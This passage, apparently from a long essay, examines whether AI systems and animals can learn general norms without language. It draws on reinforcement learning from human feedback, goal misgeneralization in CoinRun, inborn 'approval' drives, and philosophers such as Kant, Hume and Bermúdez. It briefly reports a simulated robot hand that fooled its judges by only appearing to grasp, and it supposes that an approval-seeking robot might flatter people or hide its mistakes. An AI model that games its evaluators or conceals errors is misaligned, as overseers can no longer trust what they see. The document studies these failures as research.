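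The robot received no words, but the people judging such clips generally needed some. In the main experiments, Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task. The contractors then conveyed this standard to the machine through judgements that contained no words. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a video of a backflip instead of a description. A network learned to rate how similar the robot's movements were to those in the video, and its ratings served as the reward. People still had to supply 350 annotations, but the video could define the target without words.

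Comparisons also have limits. Skalse and colleagues found that a judge who never makes mistakes reveals only which clip is better, whereas one who sometimes does can also reveal how much better, because mistakes are more common when the clips are close in quality. Judges can also respond only to what they see. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges already knew what grasping was, so they needed a second camera rather than a fuller description of the task.

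### Inborn drives

Infants have evolved drives that make some outcomes rewarding, though nobody describes a task to them at birth. They acquire much of the rest of what they value from the people around them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, has proposed that engineers might give a machine something similar.

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns almost everything from experience and a part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains inborn drives and sends out rewards. It is hard to explain how an inborn drive could concern something like letting a friend down. Genes cannot simply attach a penalty to the concept of a friend, because a baby's brain doesn't have that concept yet and it will later take shape somewhat differently in every brain. Byrnes suggests that inborn circuits respond to crude cues, such as faces and voices. These responses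 then train the brain to produce a signal when it is thinking about a person, even an absent one, and the drive can act on that signal.

In 2025 Byrnes described one such drive as "approval reward". On this account, people enjoy both receiving and imagining the approval of those they admire, which could explain why someone keeps a norm when nobody is watching. Such a drive would also greatly reduce what a designer has to specify. A robot with this drive could learn to walk clockwise in one café and anticlockwise in another without having either rule in its code.

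Programmers would still have to write the drive into the code, and small differences in its design could matter a great deal. A robot that sought approval might keep people safe, or flatter them, or hide its mistakes. For now, the proposal is a hypothesis about the brain that has not been tested as a way to build machines. But children show that a learner can have values that nobody wrote down as a reward. Chai and Railton warn against expecting the same of AI systems, which have not undergone the long selection that favoured sociable dispositions in our ancestors. They also think that applying ethical principles takes skills that people acquire through practice and cannot reduce to rules. If so, a machine would need such practice even if somebody had explained the principles to it in words.

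### The right reward and the wrong goal

Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, but people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use this analogy in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to explain how a machine can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent played as skilfully as before but ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, even though only reaching the coin earned points.

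In another experiment, they rewarded an agent for finding a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, just as the café robot's had not settled whether to avoid dark tiles or boiling water.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level taught the agent to find it anywhere in a level. An agent trained without this variation learns little about the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), such an agent got it in 59.1% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, and the difference may only reflect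 its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. *CoinRun* also describes an agent with a different learning method that kept learning in the new levels without any reward information there. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

In these experiments, writing the correct reward function did not give the agent the correct goal, so explicit specification is not sufficient. A few misplaced coins did much to correct the goal without any words, so the learner did not need language in this case. But somebody first had to notice that the coin's position was a problem, which is easy in a game with one coin. In a café, the danger might coincide with the colour of the floor, the time of day, the noise from the kitchen or something nobody has thought of, and people who can discuss these possibilities will probably find more of them.

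### Reasons and examples

A learner that understood language might not need so many varied examples, because someone could tell it which feature matters and why. In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of training older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved the model's behaviour on that test but not in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better and reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test put the model itself in the dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

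This is some evidence that reasons carry over to new situations better than examples of correct conduct do. It also supports LaCroix's weaker conclusion. LaCroix doubts that current language models understand anything, but requires only a functional grasp of language. A model whose conduct improves after it reads about principles seems to have some of this grasp.

The experiment cannot show whether a learner without language could do as well, because both kinds of training it compared, including the examples, used words. The training may also have relied on connections between reasons and conduct that the model had already learned from human writing. It is also unclear whether the reasons themselves made the difference. Advice on many people's dilemmas may be more varied than a set of cases resembling one test, and in CoinRun variety alone was enough.

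A version without words would reward two groups of robots for keeping people from harm. One group would train in many cafés with different dangers, such as boiling water, broken glass or a wet floor. The other would train for just as long on small variations of a single café. If the first group then kept customers away from a new kind of danger, such as a loose cable, and the second did not, varied experience would have given the robots some of what Claude appears to gain from reasons.

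## Whether a norm can be general without words to express it

A robot that trained around boiling water and broken glass and then kept customers away from a loose cable would behave as if it had learned something general. In English we might put it as "Keep everyone away from anything that could hurt them." A learner without language has no words for "everyone" and "anything", and some philosophers think it lacks the corresponding thoughts too. Whether it needs them depends on which of three things we mean by calling a norm universal.

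A norm may cover every case of a kind, as a rule against touching hot pans covers pans not yet made. It may treat all individuals alike, as a queue does when people are served in order of arrival regardless of status. Or it may bind every agent in every community, as many people think the prohibition of torture binds officials even where the law permits it. A norm can be universal in one of these ways and not in the others. For example, a family rule that the eldest son eats first covers every meal, but it favours one child and doesn't bind other families.

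### Covering every case

A smoke alarm responds to smoke in any room where someone installs it, without representing all rooms or all smoke. Tracking a norm includes covering new cases like this, which is why *NormGym* tested its newcomers in layouts they had not seen. No mechanism works in every case, but stating a norm in a sentence doesn't guarantee that either. A cook who sincerely says "Never touch a hot pan" will still burn himself on one he does not recognise as hot.

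*Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation* (Bermúdez, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of general belief. Someone may believe of every tiger that it is dangerous, or may believe that every tiger is dangerous. Only the second belief has "every" as part of its content, and Bermúdez thinks that only the second requires language. A deer that fears each tiger it meets could have the first, which seems to be all that tracking a norm requires.

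The difference matters when an exception turns up. A woman who believes that every tiger is dangerous learns that she was wrong when she meets a tame one, and she may start to wonder about other tigers, whereas the deer may just stop fearing this one. Similarly, someone who holds that nobody may ever take food from an infant has to restate the norm if she accepts that a parent may take away a poisonous berry. A learner that only reacts to cases can come to react differently to berries without restating anything.

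### Exchanging the names

Suppose a machine at a kennel divides 12 biscuits among three dogs, Ash, Bramble and Clover, in proportion to the hours since each last ate. If x lists the hours and f(x) lists the biscuits, then

x = (1, 2, 3) gives f(x) = (2, 4, 6)

Now let Ash and Clover exchange places, so that Ash has gone three hours without food and Clover one. Write π for the exchange. The machine receives πx = (3, 2, 1) and gives out (6, 4, 2), which is also what we get by exchanging the first and last shares in the original division. In general,

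f(πx) = πf(x)

for any way of rearranging the dogs. A machine that always gave Ash half the biscuits and split the rest would fail this test. It would give (6, 3, 3) before and after the exchange, but exchanging the original shares gives (3, 3, 6).

Engineers can build a network that passes whatever it learns. A small network g scores one dog at a time, using the same weights for each, and the machine divides the biscuits in proportion to the scores:

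share of dog i = 12 × g(xᵢ) ÷ (g(x₁) + g(x₂) + g(x₃))

As long as the scores are positive, swapping two dogs swaps their scores without changing the total, so their shares swap too. This holds even for the network's random weights before training. Ten dogs can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and the network would pass the test for all of them without representing "all dogs" or "any dog".

Someone who thinks, like Churchland, that norms can reside in trained abilities has good reason to call this tracking. The machine conforms to a norm against favouritism, even with dogs it has never fed, because its mechanism responds to hunger and has no access to names.

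The test excludes favouring an individual as such, but it allows favouring a rank or a colour. A network that passes might still give the most biscuits to the dogs that have just eaten. If its measurements include coat colour, it might favour brown dogs, and the equation would still hold, because a dog's colour goes with it when it changes places. Chimpanzees' submissive greetings also pass, because they change direction when ranks do. Somebody therefore still has to decide which features may count. At the kennel, the engineers made much of that decision when they chose what to measure.

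Kant would deny that the machine acts on a universal principle, even if it divides things fairly. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its idea of a law. He also described a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as anyone else because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper's prices would pass the relabelling test, but Kant held that his conduct merely agrees with duty. To act on a universal principle, the shopkeeper would have to ask whether he could will that everyone act as he does. *Kantian Animal Moral Psychology* (2024) objects that philosophers such as Korsgaard, who exclude animals from morality because they lack reason, use "rationality" in more than one sense. That objection might support the case for a chimpanzee, but not for a biscuit machine,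 which doesn't consider anything.

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), R. M. Hare gave a reason based on what moral words commit a speaker to. He argued that anyone who says a person ought to do something must say the same of everyone in a relevantly similar situation, herself included. His example is a man who wants to have his debtor imprisoned but is in debt himself. If the man says he ought to have his debtor imprisoned, he has to accept that his own creditor ought to imprison him. This difficulty doesn't arise for the kennel machine, because it is not on the list of biscuit recipients.

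An animal that divides food is usually on the list itself, so we could give it a harder test by including it in the exchange. A chimpanzee would pass if it left the larger share to a hungrier companion as often as it took the larger share when it was the hungrier one. Hare would still deny that the chimpanzee had accepted the impartial norm it tracked, because it would not have prescribed anything to anyone.

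### Binding outsiders

Relabelling concerns those who receive the food, but a norm that binds every agent also applies to whoever hands out the food, including strangers who have never heard of the norm. When a three-year-old boy fell into the gorilla enclosure at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois, a gorilla named Binti Jua cradled him and kept the other gorillas away until keepers could reach him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals. Her concern evidently extended beyond her own species, but caring for an outsider is different from holding outsiders to a norm.

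Turiel asked children whether hitting would still be wrong at a school that allowed it. We could run a similar test on a monkey, without using words, by moving it to a group that eats different food and lets adults hit infants. The male vervets that moved switched to the colour of corn their new group ate. If a monkey changed its diet like this but still protested when adults hit infants, its attitude to hitting would not depend on local practice.

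The monkey would not need a thought about "anyone" to do this. It might even need less than a monkey that protested only against its own group, since it would not have to tell members from strangers. But then its protest might express only a dislike of hitting wherever it occurs. Saying that a norm binds people who reject it means claiming that it has authority over them, and it is hard to see which pattern of protests would express that claim rather than the dislike. Tracking comes less close to capturing this kind of universality than the other two.

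### Seeing past one's own position

David Hume thought that feelings become moral only when we correct them for how near or distant their objects are to us. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he observed that a faithful servant may inspire more affection in us than Brutus, the Roman statesman, whom we know only from history. We don't conclude that the servant is the better man, because we realize we would admire Brutus more if we had known him. Hume called this taking up a general point of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he therefore denied that animals have a sense of virtue or vice.

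Hume compared the correction to the way we allow for distance when we judge how big something is. This comparison gives some support to the idea that animals could make the correction, because many of them can recognise an object's size from near or far without words. A rat that freed a stranger as readily as its cagemate would be making a similar allowance for familiarity. However, Hume thought people make the correction because they could hardly talk to one another about people's characters if each of them spoke only from their own position. Animals have less need to agree about absent third parties, so they may lack the motive for the correction even if they are capable of it.

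Even Frans de Waal was reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being. He wrote in 2013 that moral emotions are "disconnected from one's immediate situation" and concern good and bad at a disinterested level. The judge must have no personal stake, and her judgement must apply beyond what is happening in front of her. Female chimpanzees that protest at an attack on someone else's infant may meet the first requirement, but they are reacting to an attack they can see or hear. The kennel machine has no stake either, but only because it has no interests at all. De Waal presumably had in mind a creature that has interests and can set them aside.

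### Thinking about a thought

Bermúdez's *Thinking without Words* (2003) gives the most explicit argument that some kinds of generality require language. He credits animals and infants with a good deal of thought, including simple forms of reasoning. For example, an animal that knows the food is in one of two places, and finds the first one empty, can go straight to the other. But he argues that certain kinds of thinking take thoughts themselves as their objects. These include attributing beliefs to others, wanting to have different desires, using "all" or "not" as logic does, and weighing whether one thing is a reason for another. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

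1. To think consciously about a thought, we have to represent it in a way that reveals how its parts fit together.
2. Only the sentences of a public language represent thoughts in this way.
3. So only creatures with a language can think about thoughts.

If the argument is sound, a creature without language can fear every tiger but cannot ask whether every tiger is dangerous. Likewise, it can follow a norm without being able to consider whether the norm is justified.

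Daphne Bernués and Marta Jorba argue in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech* that people's silent talk to themselves is too fragmentary to lay out the structure of a thought. Someone who suddenly thinks "The meeting!" has not laid out that structure. If an unconscious process fills in the rest, the words seem superfluous. If the person fills it in consciously, the clearest result would look more like a formula in logic than like anything people say to themselves. Bermúdez replies that the unconscious process comes first, so the words reach us already interpreted, and that their role is to make the thought available for inspection.

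This argument is a reasonable defence of the role that words play in people, but a weaker defence of the claim that nothing else could play it. *In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts* suggests that the argument may confuse thoughts with what carries them, or what carries a thought with what we use to keep it in mind. Artificial learners raise a similar doubt. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents weighed the evidence for norms written in a formal notation, which showed the structure of each norm but which the agents never used to communicate. Bermúdez could call the notation a language, and people did write it, but then his argument would establish that a learner needs structured representations, not that it needs to speak.

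### Matching relations

To track a norm of equal sharing across both grapes and nuts, a learner has to respond to a relation, the equality of the shares, and ignore what is being shared. The psychologist David Premack devised a test of roughly this ability. An animal sees a sample pair and chooses between two other pairs. If the sample is AA, the correct choice is XX and not YZ. If the sample is BC, the correct choice is YZ. The correct pair never contains anything from the sample, so the animal cannot succeed by looking for the same object.

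Gentner, Shao and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning same and different relations* that Premack's chimpanzee Sarah, who had learned a system of plastic symbols, got every trial right. Four chimpanzees raised similarly but without symbols were still at chance after 15 sessions with feedback. Premack concluded that language provides a code for abstract relations. *Sameness Versus Difference* describes how chimpanzees learn such symbols. The trainer teaches them to put one plastic "word" between two oranges and another between a banana and an apple, and most then place the words correctly between new objects.

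Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, tested three chimpanzees that had trained with tokens but had not had Sarah's language training. All three matched relations as well as Sarah did, although they received a reward whichever pair they chose. Gentner and colleagues add that Sarah and these three needed between 32 and 96 trials to pass, while a fifth chimpanzee, which had never had tokens for "same" and "different", did not pass within 128.

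Both sides can cite this result as support. Thompson and colleagues credit the tokens and "not language per se". The three chimpanzees had no grammar and did not need to communicate, so whatever helped them was much less than a language. But a token for "same" does something that words also do. Once a chimpanzee associates the token with both AA and XX, it can match the pairs by matching the tokens, which makes a hard problem easy. Clark makes a similar point about labels. Also, people with language made the tokens and decided which pairs each one went with.

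Children seem to benefit in a similar way. Stella Christie and Dedre Gentner found that three-year-olds failed a version of the task but passed it after learning to label pairs as "same" or "different". Yet *Representations of Abstract Relations in Infancy* reports that even three-month-olds who have grown used to pairs of identical things generalise the relation to new pairs. The labels may therefore help children keep a relation in mind and use it, rather than notice it.

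Birds provide the best evidence that a learner can match relations without tokens. Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015), in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, first taught two hooded crows to match single cards by colour, shape or number of items. They then mixed in trials that the crows could solve only by matching relations. On these trials both cups held mealworms, so the crows could not learn the answer from the reward, and a screen kept them from picking up cues from the experimenter. Across the first sessions with each kind of card, the crows chose correctly on 56 of 72 such trials, slightly better than on trials where they could match the objects themselves. Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues, in *Analogical reasoning in amazons*, report that amazon parrots also matched relations without training on that task.

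Smirnova and colleagues conclude that long experience with sameness can take the place of a symbol for it. They also warn that the crows may not solve the problem as people do. Species clearly matters, since only 6 of the 28 baboons that Gentner and colleagues mention passed, after at least 15,400 trials.

It is less clear what the birds have grasped. Nelson, in *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities*, argues that they must have concepts, because what Sellars called picturing cannot explain their success. A mental map can mark each large object as large, but it cannot include sameness, which is not an object. However, a bird might instead register how much each pair varies and choose the pair that varies about as much as the sample. Pigeons seem to do this with arrays of 16 items but fail with pairs, and crows might just be better at it. Either way, the crows responded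 to a relation without having a word for it, so this kind of abstractness does not stop them from tracking a norm.

Reversing a relation may be harder. People who learn to choose B when they see A, and C when they see B, will usually also choose A when they see B or C, without further training. *Is Reference a Relation of Equivalence or Sameness?* reports that such reversals are generally absent in animals and in children with few verbal skills, and that animals show parts of the pattern only after extensive training. This is some of the better evidence for a link with language, although children who talk more may also be more advanced in other ways. If the link extends to conduct, a learner without language might have to learn "I may not take yours" and "You may not take mine" separately.

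### When norms conflict

Suppose the café robot has learned that people walk clockwise around the tables and that nobody walks past the hatch. A delivery then blocks part of the room, so the only clockwise route to a customer goes past the hatch. The robot predicts disapproval of 0.9 for passing the hatch and 0.8 for going anticlockwise, so it goes anticlockwise. It has resolved the conflict between the norms without detecting it, much as a hungry and tired person may go to bed without considering that the two needs conflict.

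With a small addition, the robot could check whether even its best option would bring disapproval more often than not, and call a member of staff if so. But a single norm that forbade every route would trigger the same call. To detect a conflict between two norms, the robot would need a separate prediction for each, which would show that each norm permits a route but no route satisfies both. The robot could do this without sentences, but it would have to keep its norms separate, and training on one overall score does not specifically train a network to do that.

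It is hard to tell whether an animal faces a conflict between norms or between wants. A dog told to stay may whine and half rise when a child cries across the room, but so may a dog that wants both its dinner and a walk. People can notice a conflict between norms before it arises. A child who has learned to obey her grandfather and never to hit her brother may ask what she should do if her grandfather tells her to hit him. A learner that can simulate situations might come across this case by itself, but someone who can put the question into words can raise it at once, and with others.

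A learner can stop following a norm without rejecting it. If people stop scowling and the robot goes back to walking anticlockwise, its training has worn off. To reject the norm, it would have to treat the norm as mistaken, which is possible only if what the community punishes can differ from what is actually wrong. Nelson cites experiments suggesting that chimpanzees can distinguish how a thing looks from how it is. That ability is related, but a chimpanzee can check a grape's real size by picking it up. It could perhaps check a norm meant to protect someone by looking at the norm's effects, but a custom such as walking clockwise offers nothing comparable to check.

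Masserman's monkeys come closest to an example, since some of them stopped pulling a chain that shocked their neighbour, despite having been trained to pull it. But nobody had taught them that they ought to pull it, so they gave up a habit rather than a norm. Bermúdez would add that a creature that rejects a norm it still feels drawn to follow must want not to be moved by it, and that this desire requires language. Korsgaard would say that the creature has to step back from the norm and judge it.

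An experiment could look for rejection without assuming that either of them is right. Researchers could raise artificial learners in a community that punishes both stealing food and eating from blue bowls, and give each learner some concern for others' distress. The learners would see that theft leaves its victims hungry and that eating from blue bowls harms nobody. Suppose one learner then stopped punishing those who ate from blue bowls, although the community still rewarded it for punishing them, and began to interfere when others punished them. If it had merely come to dislike punishment, it would also punish thieves less. If it still punished thieves just as hard, it would have singled out the norm that protected nobody, despite its training.
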